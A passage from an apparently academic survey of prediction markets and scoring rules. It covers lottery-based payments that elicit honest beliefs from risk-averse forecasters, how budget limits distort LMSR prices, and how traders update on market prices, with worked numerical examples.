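The right side depends only on the operator's payments, but the left side varies with the trader's utility function unless the two payments are equal, in which case it is 1 for everybody. A rule that rewards honesty must make g₁ − g₀ grow as the report rises, so the two payments can be equal for at most one report. In a market scoring rule that report is the current price, since a trader who leaves the price alone neither gains nor loses. This explains the one exception Karimi and Dimitrov found, a trader whose belief already equals the price.

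### Paying in chances of a prize

The solution is to fix the prize and let the forecast determine the chance of winning it. The operator announces a prize, say $100, and the forecaster reports a probability r. After the outcome is known, the operator computes a score between 0 and 1, draws a random number from the same range, and pays the $100 if the number is below the score. A suitable score is the quadratic (or Brier) score, which is 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happened and 1 − r² if it did not.

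Let M be the prize and W the forecaster's other wealth. Expected utility is then

u(W) + [u(W + M) − u(W)] × (overall chance of winning).

The bracket is positive for anyone who prefers more money to less, and the report does not affect it. Risk-averse and risk-seeking people therefore both want the highest overall chance of winning. Under the quadratic score, this chance is 1 − π(1 − π) − (r − π)², which is highest when r = π.

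The table shows the chances for someone who believes the probability is 0.80. The last column assumes that the operator instead pays $100 times the score. It shows the guaranteed amount that a forecaster with exponential utility and a = 0.01 would value as much as that uncertain payment.

| Report | Chance of winning if "yes" | Chance of winning if "no" | Overall chance | Value of the same score paid in dollars |
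|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | $75.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.80 | $79.67 |
| 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.83 | $81.62 |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.84 | $80.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.83 | $77.08 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | $70.46 |

This forecaster does best by reporting about 0.72 when paid in dollars, and the best report falls to 0.60 with a = 0.05. If the payment is instead a chance at $100, the best report is 0.80 in both cases. The incentive is still weak near the best report, because reporting 0.70 instead of 0.80 lowers the chance of winning the $100 by one percentage point.

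Schlag and van der Weele trace the idea to a 1961 paper by the statistician Cedric Smith. Its origin is a little unclear, because Smith wrote that he had adapted it from Leonard Savage, but Savage credited Smith in 1971. In 1979, Roth and Malouf were the first to use such payments in an experiment, to make people in a bargaining game behave as if they were risk-neutral.

In 1981 the economist David Grether proposed a version that needs no scoring formula. The operator draws a number x between 0 and 1. When x is below the forecaster's report, the forecaster wins the prize if the event happens. When x is above the report, the forecaster enters a lottery and wins the prize with probability x, whether or not the event happens. Someone who believes the event has a probability of 0.80 would rather bet on the event when x is 0.75 and enter the lottery when x is 0.85. Only a report of 0.80 gives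 them the better option for every x.

Later work on prediction markets most often cites Franklin Allen's 1987 rule, which uses a draw from a more complicated distribution. Schlag and van der Weele show that Allen's rule gives the same expected payoffs as the randomised quadratic score.

Later results are more general. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance*, point out that any proper score with an upper and a lower limit works once the operator rescales it to run from 0 to 1. They credit Nicolas Lambert with characterising, in 2011, all the scoring rules that induce honesty when preferences are unknown. Similarly, Dughmi and Peres (2012), in *Mechanisms for Risk Averse Agents, Without Loss*, prove that a designer can convert an auction or similar mechanism that induces honesty from risk-neutral people into one that induces honesty from any risk-averse person.

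The logarithmic score has no lower limit, so an operator must restrict the forecasts, for instance to between 0.01 and 0.99, before turning LMSR payments into chances of winning.

### What the lottery method still assumes

The forecaster has to combine two uncertainties correctly, first the event and then the draw. In the example, this means treating an 80% chance of a 96% chance, plus a 20% chance of a 36% chance, as a plain 84% chance. Sandroni and Shmaya assume only that forecasters can do this and that they prefer a higher chance of the larger prize, so the method also works for people who do not maximise expected utility.

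People who fail to combine the two stages can still report probabilities that differ from their beliefs. For example, someone might rate each draw by the square root of its chance of winning, then average the ratings over the event's possible outcomes. If this person believes the event has a probability of 0.80, their best report is 0.74. Laboratory evidence on whether people handle such lotteries correctly is mixed.

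The forecaster must also have no outside stake in the event. The earlier trader with a = 0.01 and a belief of 0.80, who will lose $100 if the event happens, reports 0.916, the same as the effective belief in the previous section. Winning the prize adds 2.72 times as much utility after the loss as without it, so this trader cares more about the chance of winning if the event happens. Changing the size of the prize does not help, because with exponential utility the ratio is 2.72 for every prize.

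Edi Karni and Zvi Safra turned this difficulty into a general claim in *The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities* (1996). The underlying problem is that choices depend on beliefs only through a product. Let v₁ be the extra utility from the prize if the event happens and v₀ the extra utility if it does not. A forecaster paid in chances then maximises

π v₁ × (chance of winning if "yes") + (1 − π) v₀ × (chance of winning if "no").

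Someone who puts the event's probability at 0.80 and values the prize equally in both cases has π v₁ four times as large as (1 − π) v₀. The same is true of someone who puts the probability at 0.50 and values the prize four times as much if the event happens. These two people make the same choices under every such scheme. Further bets on the event would not let an experimenter measure v₁/v₀, because they too would reveal only the product of probability and value.

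*Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (Karni, 1999) presents an experimental design for eliciting probabilities from people who value money differently depending on the event, provided they satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Any such design also needs some restriction on how that value varies with the event.

### From one forecaster to a sequence of traders

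Dimitrov, Sami and Epelman (2015), in *Subsidized Prediction Mechanisms for Risk-Averse Agents*, extend the method to traders who report one after another. Fortnow and Sami (2012), in *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules*, describe the result as an extension of Allen's lottery technique. Payments are random, and each trader does best by reporting honestly, however risk-averse they are, as long as they ignore the effect on later reports. But each trader's expected reward, relative to the value of their information, shrinks exponentially as the number of traders grows. Dimitrov and colleagues prove that any mechanism that makes honest reporting optimal in this way, and has some other natural properties, must sometimes give a trader an exponentially small reward.

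In a scheme made up for illustration, honest reporting is best for any attitude to risk, but the reward for it shrinks as more traders take part. Traders report in turn, and the operator publishes each report as the new forecast. With n traders, each wins a prize with probability equal to their own quadratic score divided by 2^(n−1). Honesty is best because a trader's report doesn't affect the divisor. The expected number of prizes never exceeds one. If the prize is $1,000, a trader who believes 0.80 gains $90 in expected winnings by reporting 0.80 instead of 0.50 when they are the only trader, and 18 cents when there are ten.

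Dividing the prize equally among the traders would shrink rewards much more slowly, but anyone could enter under several names and collect several shares. An ordinary market scoring rule does not have this problem, because a trader who splits one trade into two successive trades earns the same total profit. Fortnow and Sami want their own mechanism to deter such splitting too.

Suppose the price is 0.50 and every participant leaves it there. A lone participant wins the single prize with probability at most 1. If that person enters twice under different names, the two entries together must not have a better chance than the single entry had, so at least one of them has a chance of at most 1/2. The operator cannot tell whether the two names belong to one person, so the same limit applies to two separate people. If the holder of that weaker entry splits it in the same way, one of the three resulting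 entries has a chance of at most 1/4. Repeating the split until there are n entries leaves one with a chance of at most 1/2^(n−1).

Rewards for information cannot be much larger. Let c be the chance of winning for someone who thinks the event has a 0.50 probability and leaves the price there. If honest reporting is best, no other report can give this person an overall chance above c. That overall chance is the average of the chances under the two outcomes, and neither can be negative, so no report can win with probability above 2c under either outcome. This limit applies even to a trader who knows the outcome. With ten places and a prize of $1,000, one trader can expect at most $3.91 even if they know the outcome. With twenty places, the limit is under half a cent.

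The LMSR avoids this by giving traders nothing to start with and letting them lose money. But for any bet that might lose money, some people are risk-averse enough to refuse it even if they think it favourable. A mechanism that works for every attitude to risk must therefore give each trader something to stake, and these gifts have to shrink to stop people from collecting them repeatedly. Fortnow and Sami's mechanism for traders with limited budgets avoids the exponential loss because it is not designed to work for every degree of risk aversion.

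### When risk aversion has a known limit

Karimi and Dimitrov object that the exponential result depends on people with unrealistic preferences, such as someone who would take a sure cent over a 99% chance of $1 million. They also note that people dislike random payments, and they know of no working prediction market that uses them. So they keep ordinary market scoring rules and ask how far a report can differ from a belief when risk aversion has a known limit. They call this difference the deviation.

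For the limit they use estimates by Babcock, Choi and Feinerman (1993), who put risk aversion, a, between 0.0002 and 0.046204 for gambles of up to $100. The least risk-averse person in this range would pay $1 to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses $100, and the most risk-averse would pay $85. With b = 100 and a starting price of 0.50, a trader who believes the probability is 0.80 would stop buying at a price of 0.796 if they were the least risk-averse and 0.561 if they were the most. The range is therefore too wide for the stopping price to reveal much about a trader's belief in a market of this size.

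The table gives the largest deviation for any belief, taking the most risk-averse trader in the range and exponential utility.

| Liquidity parameter b | Largest deviation, starting price 0.50 | Largest deviation, starting price anywhere from 0.01 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.94 |

The starting price matters because an extreme price can be far from the trader's belief. At b = 10, the most cautious trader with a belief of 0.80 raises a price of 0.50 to 0.721, but a price of 0.01 only to 0.377.

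Karimi and Dimitrov choose b to cap both the operator's possible loss and the deviation. Their worst case covers every starting price between 0 and 1. With the LMSR and exponential utility, the largest deviation approaches 1 for every b, because the starting price can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. The calculation is useful only if the operator keeps prices away from these extremes. An operator who opens at 0.50 and accepts a deviation of 0.08 for the first trader could set b at a little under 10, but later traders may face a more extreme price and deviate by more.

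Switching scoring rules does not remove the trade-off between accurate reports and stable prices. Karimi and Dimitrov prove that if one market scoring rule produces larger deviations between traders' reports and their beliefs than another, its price also moves less for each share bought.

With three or more outcomes, a limit on risk aversion is harder to use. When there are only two outcomes, a risk-averse trader's report lies between the price and the trader's belief, but Karimi (2017), in *Essays in Corporate Prediction Markets*, shows that this need not hold when there are more. Suppose an LMSR with b = 100 prices three election candidates at 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and a trader with risk aversion a = 0.01 believes their chances are 0.50, 0.01 and 0.49. The trader's belief about the first candidate equals the price, yet the trader's best trade raises that price to 0.78.

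## Theory: a trader with a limited budget

Even a trader who cares only about expected profit stops buying when the money runs out. Fortnow and Sami define the natural budget of a trade as its largest loss over all possible outcomes. A trader with a budget of B dollars picks the trade with the highest expected profit among those whose natural budget is at most B. This is an extreme form of risk aversion, because the trader minds each dollar of loss up to B equally but refuses any trade that might lose more.

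A trader's own finances or a platform's rules can limit their budget. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) gives a limit of $850 for PredictIt, an American political market, in 2024, and a maximum total investment of $500 per trader for the Iowa Electronic Markets. On exchanges like these, budgets affect how much each trader's belief influences the price. With an automated market maker, a budget determines how far one trader can move the price.

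### How far $30 moves the price

With an LMSR, the trader can afford a trade only if the profit, b ln(pᵢ′/pᵢ), is at least −B for every outcome i, which means that

pᵢ′ ≥ pᵢ e^(−B/b).

The budget therefore limits how far the trader can push any price *down*. With B = $30 and b = 100, no price can fall by more than 26%.

Suppose a trader with $30 believes the probability of "yes" is 0.80 and the price is 0.50. The $30 is only enough to buy 53.0 shares of "yes", which raises the price of "yes" to 0.630 and lowers the price of "no" from 0.50 to 0.370. The table shows what the trader would do with other budgets.

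| Budget | Final price | Shares bought | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.505 | 2.0 | $0.59 |
| $10 | 0.548 | 19.1 | $5.27 |
| $30 | 0.630 | 53.0 | $12.44 |
| $60 | 0.726 | 97.2 | $17.79 |
| $91.63 or more | 0.800 | 138.6 | $19.27 |

The first dollar a trader spends has the highest expected profit, because the first shares are the cheapest. Frongillo and Waggoner propose as an axiom that a trader with any budget, however small, should be able to find a trade with a positive expected profit. The LMSR satisfies this axiom, but some markets do not. In a market where traders report only which outcome is most likely, a trader who changes the current answer might gain $1 if the new answer is right and lose $1 if the old answer is right. A trader with less than $1 cannot make that trade.

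### A lower limit on the belief

A trader with $30 and a belief above 0.630 buys 53.0 shares and leaves the price at 0.630, whether that belief is 0.65 or 0.99. An observer who doesn't know the budget can conclude only that the buyer's belief is at least 0.630.

An observer who knows the budget can infer the trader's exact belief if the trader has money left. If a trader with $30 spends $22.31 and stops at a price of 0.60, the budget did not limit the purchase, so the belief is 0.60. When the price starts at 0.50, the observer can infer any belief between 0.370 and 0.630 this way. Outside that range, the observer learns only whether the belief is above or below it.

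A risk-averse trader's purchase also gives only a lower limit on their belief, but an observer who knows how risk-averse the trader is can recover the belief itself. A trader with unlimited money, a belief of 0.80 and a risk aversion of about 0.016 would also stop buying at 0.630. If this trader's belief rose to 0.90, they would buy more and push the price higher. The trader who has already spent the whole $30 can't buy more when their belief rises, so the price would stay at 0.630.

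The trade also reveals the belief if the market opens at 0.73 or higher, because $30 is then enough to move the price to 0.80. The operator can get the same result by lowering b. At b = 32, a trader with $30 can move the price from 0.50 to 0.80, but a trader with the same budget who believes 0.99 can reach that price only if b is below 8. No single b works for every belief, because the cost of moving the price grows without limit as the price approaches certainty.

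A trader who has spent everything also stops reacting to the market. Suppose other people push the price back from 0.630 to 0.50. The trader still believes the probability is 0.80 and would like to buy more, but has no money left to cover the extra loss if the answer is "no". An observer might mistake the lack of trades for a change of mind.

### Three candidates and one budget

With two outcomes, the price at least moves towards the trader's belief. With three or more, some prices can move away from it.

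Suppose Ames, Burke and Cole are running for an office, and an LMSR with b = 100 prices each at one third. A trader puts their chances at 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60. Maximising expected profit within the loss limits gives a simple rule for each final price:

pᵢ′ = the larger of pᵢ e^(−B/b) and kμᵢ,

where μᵢ is the trader's probability for candidate i, and k is whatever number makes the prices add up to 1. The trader pushes some prices down as far as the budget allows and keeps the others in proportion to the beliefs.

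| Budget | Ames | Burke | Cole | Candidates whose victory would cost the whole budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | – |
| $10 | 0.302 | 0.302 | 0.397 | Ames, Burke |
| $21.36 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.462 | Ames, Burke |
| $30 | 0.247 | 0.277 | 0.476 | Ames |
| $60 | 0.183 | 0.301 | 0.516 | Ames |
| $100 | 0.123 | 0.323 | 0.554 | Ames |
| $189.71 | 0.050 | 0.350 | 0.600 | Ames |

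The trader thinks Burke is slightly underpriced, at 0.333 against a belief of 0.35, yet every budget in the table up to $100 leaves Burke's price lower than it started. A trader with little money spends it all on Cole, the better bargain, which pushes down both other prices. With a budget above $21.36, the trader also buys Burke. With $30, the trader buys 65.5 shares of Cole and 11.6 of Burke, still too few of Burke to offset the effect of buying Cole.

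If the trader had moved prices straight towards their belief, a $30 budget would have run out at prices of 0.247, 0.338 and 0.415, and the expected profit would have been $12.13 instead of $13.40.

### Why another scoring rule does not help

Fortnow and Sami prove that, with three or more outcomes, no scoring rule makes a trader with a limited budget always move the prices in a straight line towards their belief. The result holds for rules whose scores vary smoothly with the forecast and meet a mild condition that all the common rules satisfy.

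The proof is by contradiction. Suppose such a rule exists, a trader's money runs out halfway between the starting forecast and the belief, and only a victory by Ames would cost the whole budget. From this halfway point, the trader can make a tiny adjustment that leaves the score for Ames unchanged and shifts score between Burke and Cole. The budget allows this, so the halfway point can be optimal only if the adjustment brings no expected gain. The ratio of the trader's probabilities for Burke and Cole must therefore equal a value that depends only on the halfway point.

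If the belief moves slightly one way and the starting forecast moves equally far the other way, the halfway point between them stays the same, and the straight-line rule would make it optimal again. But the ratio of the two probabilities can now be different, so the same point would need two different ratios. In the LMSR, the required ratio is that of the final prices, so the trader with $30 leaves Burke and Cole at 0.277 and 0.476, in the same proportion as 0.35 and 0.60.

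Fortnow and Sami also show that, for any such rule and starting forecast, there is a budget at which a whole region of beliefs leads to the same report. An observer could infer a trader's belief despite a curved path if each belief led to a different end point, but at this budget the observer cannot tell the beliefs in that region apart.

The proof depends on finding a report at which two loss limits bind together, say those for Ames and Burke. Any other report the trader can afford does at least as well if Ames or Burke wins. It must therefore do worse if Cole wins, since otherwise nobody would have reason to choose the original report, and the rule would not be proper. A trader whose belief equals the original report prefers it to every affordable alternative. Traders who give Cole a higher chance, and both rivals lower ones, prefer it even more strongly. These traders would move the report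 further if they had more money.

In the example, people with $30 who believe (0.10, 0.10, 0.80), (0.25, 0.05, 0.70) and (0.02, 0.30, 0.68) all buy 71.8 shares of Cole and leave the prices at 0.247, 0.247 and 0.506. Even an observer who knows the budget learns only that the buyer thinks Ames and Burke are each less than about half as likely to win as Cole. Later traders learn no more than this, so they cannot fully combine the buyer's information with their own. Fortnow and Sami prove the result for three outcomes and expect it to hold for more.

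### Two questions, one budget

Forecasts often concern several events, such as whether a hurricane will strike a city this year and whether one will strike next year. If these two events are independent, two probabilities describe the whole forecast. Fortnow and Sami prove that even then, no smooth scoring rule always leads a trader with a limited budget to move the forecast straight towards their belief. The result also holds when each event has its own market.

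Suppose each question has its own LMSR with b = 100 and a starting price of 0.50, and a trader with $30 believes the probability is 0.80 for this year's question and 0.60 for next year's. The trader spends all $30 on this year's contract, which raises its price to 0.630. Even at that price, another dollar would buy shares with an expected payoff of $1.27, compared with $1.20 for a dollar spent on next year's contract, so next year's price stays at 0.50.

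The same would happen for any belief about next year between about 0.365 and 0.635. A trader with a limited budget may disagree with a price by more than ten percentage points and still not trade, because they have a better use for the money. Under the three assumptions, a trader who saw a price would decline to trade only if they agreed with it exactly.

### Asking traders to deposit their budgets

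Fortnow and Sami get round their own impossibility results by restricting how a trader may spend a budget. In their Scaled Scoring Mechanism, each trader reports a forecast and a budget, and deposits the budget in advance. Let M be the largest loss that any permitted change of forecast could cause under the original scoring rule. The mechanism computes

λ = the smaller of 1 and (deposit / M),

moves the published forecast a fraction λ of the way to the trader's report, and pays λ times what the market scoring rule would have paid for going the whole way. (The manuscript prints "max" where this formula needs the smaller number. As printed, traders could lose more than they had deposited.)

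Scaling every possible payment by the same λ does not change which report is best, so a trader who trades once does best by reporting honestly. Expected profit rises with the deposit, so a trader gains nothing by depositing less than the full budget, and cannot deposit more. The published forecast always moves straight towards the trader's belief, and an observer who knows the deposit can divide the movement by λ to recover that belief. Fortnow and Sami also prove that the operator's worst possible loss is no larger than under the ordinary market scoring rule, and that a trader cannot gain by splitting the budget between several names that report one after another.

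The drawback of this mechanism is that traders stake only a small part of their money. It needs a limit on losses, so suppose an LMSR with b = 100 restricts forecasts to between 0.01 and 0.99. Then M is $459.51, and a deposit of $30 gives λ = 0.065. A trader who believes 0.80 moves the forecast from 0.50 only to 0.520, whereas the ordinary LMSR would have reached 0.630. The trader can lose at most $5.98 of the $30, and expects to earn $1.26 instead of $12.44. If the trader is right, the published forecast is much less accurate, but anyone who knows the deposit can divide the change in the forecast by λ and learn more about the trader's belief than they could from the ordinary price.

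Fortnow and Sami compare this enforced caution to the Kelly rule, which makes a bettor's money grow fastest in the long run but lowers short-term expected profit. They argue that better information for later traders may outweigh the smaller price movements.

A similar problem arises when people bet at the same time. In a wagering mechanism, each person submits a forecast and a wager, and an operator redistributes the wagers in favour of the better forecasts. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) explains that the wager is the most the bettor is willing to lose, and that the best-known family, weighted-score mechanisms, makes honest reporting optimal. But according to *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* (2018), bettors in these mechanisms lose only a small fraction of their wagers whatever happens. Randomizing the payments reduces the problem, but in the earliest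 version of this remedy, nobody ever loses a whole wager when the number of bettors is finite.

Fortnow and Sami acknowledge that traders may be able to borrow, which is a weakness of the Scaled Scoring Mechanism. The trader in the example risks only $5.98, so a lender could safely advance more money against the deposit, but this would undo the incentive for honesty. With enough credit to deposit the full $459.51, the trader would do best to report 0.630, as in the ordinary LMSR, because that report risks exactly the $30 the trader owns and has an expected profit of $12.44.

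### The geometry of a budget

*Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (Devanur, Dudík and colleagues, 2015) describes where the price ends up for any budget. The prices of the three candidates can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty that one of them wins. The trader's belief is another point in the triangle. The paper proves that the trader's best affordable purchase moves the price to a point in the convex hull of the belief and the corners for any candidates whose win would cost the trader the whole budget. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all.

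With $30, only the limit for Ames binds, so the final price lies on the line from the Ames corner to the trader's belief, 79% of the way to the belief. With $10, the limits for Ames and Burke both bind, and the final price lies in the triangle formed by the belief and those two corners. With more than $189.71, no limit binds, and the final price equals the belief.

An observer can use this result to infer the trader's belief from the final price. If only the limit for Ames binds, the belief must lie on the line from the Ames corner through the final price, at that price or beyond it. The observer then knows how likely the trader thinks Burke is relative to Cole, and that the trader's probability for Ames is no higher than its final price. If the limits for Ames and Burke both bind, the observer can't infer the relative likelihood of Burke and Cole either, and can only place the belief in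 a region.

The trade must also lose the same amount under every outcome whose limit binds, which explains Fortnow and Sami's results. If the trader must lose equal sums under Ames and Burke, the only possible trade is to buy Cole, and a small change in the belief doesn't alter it. The price therefore moves the same way for two slightly different beliefs. Straight lines to those beliefs point in different directions, so the price cannot follow both.

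### When small budgets add up

A small budget does less harm if other traders with the same belief can keep moving the price from where the first trader stopped. Devanur and colleagues call a market "budget additive" if two traders who share a belief and have budgets B and B′ together move the price exactly as far as one trader with budget B + B′ would.

The LMSR has this property. Three traders who believe 0.80 and have $10 each raise the price from 0.50 to 0.548, 0.591 and then 0.630. One trader with $30 would also stop at 0.630. With two outcomes, this is because each trader multiplies the price of "no" by e^(−B/b), and multiplying these factors adds the budgets in the exponent. The property also holds for the three candidates, even though the first traders buy only Cole and later ones buy Burke as well.

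Additivity also holds across a set of independent questions, each with its own LMSR. Devanur and colleagues call this arrangement the industry standard of the time and list Inkling Markets, Consensus Point, Microsoft and Yahoo! among the companies that used it. An operator can choose b based on how much money traders with the same belief have in total, regardless of how it is divided among them. For example, traders who believe the probability is 0.80 and have $1,000 in total can move the price from 0.50 to 0.80 if b is at most about 1,090.

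The quadratic market scoring rule, the other common choice, is additive for a single question with a contract on each outcome and for a set of independent yes/no questions, but not for every set of securities. Devanur and colleagues give a counterexample with two securities and three possible outcomes. The two securities pay ($0, $0), ($1.80, $0) or ($6.00, $4.20), depending on the outcome. Their prices start at $2.70 and $0.90, and every trader expects payoffs of $2.70 and $1.80.

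One trader with a budget of $1.215 can move both prices to these expectations. When the same $1.215 is split among three traders, who have 9, 56 and 56.5 cents, they move the prices only to $2.56 and $1.71. The first trader lowers the price of the first security to $2.40, despite agreeing with its original price.

The difference arises because a single trader can use earlier gains to offset later losses. The first trader's purchase would earn 45 cents if both securities pay nothing, which is the outcome that limits the later traders. The later traders can't use that gain, so the three together risk no more than 93 cents of their $1.215.

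The three payoffs, drawn as points, form a triangle with an angle wider than 90 degrees. Devanur and colleagues prove that a market is additive if its outcomes satisfy a condition that rules out such angles, with distances measured in a way that depends on the cost function. They conjecture that the condition is also necessary. A market with the same three payoffs would be additive under the generalised LMSR, because distances are different under that cost function. Any market with one yes/no contract is additive, whatever its cost function.

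### A simpler rule that traders would not choose

Abernethy and colleagues also study traders with limited budgets, but they assume how these traders behave instead of deriving it. Let F be the cost of moving the market all the way to a trader's belief. They assume that a trader whose budget α is less than F buys a fraction α/F of the shares needed to get there.

For a trader with $30 and a belief of 0.80, the fraction is 30/91.63 = 0.327. The trader buys 45.4 shares and stops at a price of 0.612. The shares cost only $25.25 because the price rises as the trader buys, so the first third of the shares costs less than a third of the total. Spending the remaining $4.75 on more shares would add $1.37 to the trader's expected profit.

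Under this rule, a more confident trader can move the price less. A trader with $30 who believes 0.95 would need $230.26 to reach that price, so the fraction falls to 0.130 and the trader stops at 0.595. With the same budget, a trader who believes 0.80 stops at 0.612. Even when the budget is public, a final price of 0.612 could therefore come from someone who believes 0.80 or from someone who believes 0.612 and had more than enough money to reach it.

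In addition, the rule limits what a trader pays in advance, which may differ from what the trader could lose. A trader who thinks the probability of "yes" is 0.20 and sells 138.6 "yes" shares receives $47.00 immediately but loses $91.63 overall if the answer is "yes". To apply the rule to this trader, the operator has to treat the sale as a purchase of "no" shares.

Abernethy and colleagues chose the rule to show that a badly informed trader can do only limited harm to the forecasts over a series of markets, while well-informed traders can expect their budgets to grow. For this they need the trade to lie between the current market state and the trader's belief, but it doesn't have to be the trader's best one.

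### A market that expects small steps

In *Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets* (2025), Nueve and Waggoner change what traders pay so that even a trader with unlimited money moves the price only part of the way to their expectation. A trader pays the current price for every share, however many they buy, plus a fee that grows with the square of the trade's size. For the same sequence of trades, the operator collects at least as much as under the usual cost function, so its worst-case loss is smaller.

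With the LMSR's price formula and b = 100, the fee is half a cent times the sum of the squares of the "yes" and "no" shares traded. A trader's best single trade in each contract is then 100 shares times the difference between their belief and the price. At a price of 0.50, a trader who believes 0.80 buys 30 "yes" shares, sells 30 "no" shares and pays a $9 fee, which moves the price to 0.646. A second trader with the same belief moves it to 0.713, and a third to 0.747. Nueve and Waggoner prove that the price approaches the shared belief as more such traders arrive.

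An observer should therefore look at the size of the trade as well as the final price. With b = 100, a purchase of thirty shares correctly implies a belief 0.30 above the starting price. But this inference depends on each person trading only once. The fee rises with the square of the trade's size, so a trader can save money by splitting a purchase into many small ones. A trader who did this would move the price close to their belief, as in an ordinary LMSR.

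The trader in this example could lose $39, so a budget of $30 cuts the trade to 24.2 shares of each kind and leaves the price at 0.619. The trade shows that the trader's belief is at least 0.742, compared with a lower limit of 0.630 from the ordinary LMSR, again provided that the trader makes only one trade.

For traders with limited budgets, Nueve and Waggoner rely on simulations. In one, the market starts almost certain of one of three outcomes. A long sequence of traders, who can each lose only 0.01, all believe that this outcome has a probability of one sixth. Prices reached the shared belief in this simulation and for every other starting point, belief and budget they tried, at a speed proportional to the budget. Nueve and Waggoner do not prove that prices always do so. There is a proof for the ordinary LMSR, because the traders' budgets add up. With b = 100, for example, it takes 9,163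 traders with one cent each to raise the price from 0.50 to 0.80.

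## Theory: a trader who learns from the market price

A trader who learns from the market price still reveals the payoff they expect, but not what they knew before seeing the price. To work that out, an observer has to know how the trader combined the price with their own information.

Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, distinguish a trader's own reasoning from outside influence. In their example, a software company runs a market on whether a program will be released in March or June. A programmer at first gives March a probability of 0.80. Over lunch he hears about technical problems, and he sees that an earlier trader has put the probability at 0.40. He lowers his estimate to 0.70 and moves the price there, so the new price matches his revised estimate. He adjusts by 0.10 in whichever direction the outside information points, so even an observer who knew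 this rule could conclude only that he had started at 0.80 or 0.60.

A trader who faces a market maker needs to update their expectation from the price only once, before trading. The trader's own purchases then raise the price, so the trader learns nothing from the rise. On an exchange, every share comes from somebody who was willing to sell it, which may be a reason to update again.

### Treating the price as earlier data

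Abernethy and colleagues model this updating with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Each trader has a private sample of data and treats the current price as the average of a "phantom" sample that earlier traders saw. If the price p stands for n observations, and the trader's own m observations average x, the trader now expects

(np + mx) / (n + m).

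Suppose a contract pays $1 if a company's next product ships on time. Four traders have each studied ten different past launches, and the price is now 0.50. The price then reflects forty launches, twenty of them on time. A new trader has studied ten other launches, eight of them on time. Combining these with the earlier forty gives 28 on-time launches out of 50, so the trader estimates the probability at 0.56. With b = 100, the trader buys 24.1 shares and expects to earn 72 cents. A trader who ignored the price would estimate 0.80, buy 138.6 shares and expect to earn $19.27.

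An observer can recover the 0.80 by reversing the calculation. If the price stood for k samples of the same size as the trader's, and the trade moved it from p to p′, the trader's own data averaged

p′ + k(p′ − p).

With k = 4, this is 0.56 + 4 × 0.06 = 0.80. With k = 1 it is 0.62, and with k = 7 it is 0.98. An observer who doesn't know k can conclude only that the trader's data averaged between 0.56 and 0.98. The size of the new sample matters too, since a trader who had found 80% of *twenty* launches on time would have moved the price to 0.60. Abernethy and colleagues recommend that the market display the number of trades so far, which traders also need to update their own expectations.

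The next table follows four traders with samples of equal size, in a market where the opening price of 0.50 counts as one sample. (Abernethy and colleagues include the opening price in the final average, but their formula gives it no weight when the first trader arrives. Counting it as one sample removes the inconsistency.)

| Trader | Average of own sample | Price if traders ignore the market | Price if traders learn from it |
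|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.650 |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.633 |
| Third | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.650 |
| Fourth | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.580 |

If the traders ignore the market price, the final price reflects only the fourth trader's estimate. If they learn from it, the final price is the average of all the samples, regardless of the order in which the traders arrive. The fourth trader then moves the price only a fifth of the way towards 0.30, so an observer who took the final price to be that trader's private estimate would be far off.

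The average is also less reliable when traders' samples overlap. If two traders studied the same ten launches, the price gives those launches double weight, and later traders can't tell.

### Clues about a settled fact

Averaging suits data about a rate, such as how often products ship on time. A different formula applies when each trader has a clue about a fact that is already settled but not yet public. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a manufacturer that made a batch of products from either good or poor materials. A product has a 1% chance of breaking in its first month if the materials are good and a 10% chance if they are poor. Each customer knows only whether their own product broke. Once the quality of the materials is known, one customer's experience doesn't help predict another's, a property called conditional independence.

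Here each clue multiplies the odds. A product is ten times as likely to break if its materials are poor, so a customer whose product broke moves the price of a "poor materials" contract from 0.50 to 0.909, and a second such customer moves it to 0.990. Whatever the starting price, in an LMSR with b = 100, a customer whose product broke buys 100 × ln 10 = 230.3 shares, and one whose product survived sells 9.5.

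An observer can therefore infer the trader's private information from the number of shares alone, while the final price shows the trader's belief after combining that information with everybody else's. If the trader in the shared example has a clue of this kind, they buy 138.6 shares whatever the starting price. That purchase moves the price from 0.50 to 0.80, or from 0.60 to 0.857, which is higher than their own evidence alone would justify. With averaging, a price that started at 0.60 would have ended between 0.60 and 0.80. To recover the private information, an observer has to know which kind the trader had.

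### Why informed people might refuse to trade

On an exchange, learning from other people's offers can stop trade altogether. The argument starts from a theorem in Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Suppose two people start with the same probabilities and then receive different private information. If their new probabilities for an event are common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end, those probabilities must be equal. Someone who learns that an equally rational person disagrees has learned something about that person's information and has to take it into account.

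A bet that both sides enter purely for profit is an open disagreement of this kind. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin, see only their own, and consider trading a contract that pays $1 if both coins land heads. If Alice sees heads, she thinks the contract is worth 50 cents and would like to buy it for 40. But she would buy only after seeing heads, so if Bob has also seen heads, he can infer from her interest that the contract will pay $1, and he won't sell it for less. So he will sell for less than $1 only if he has seen tails, which makes the contract worthless. Alice can work this out, so she won't buy at any price.

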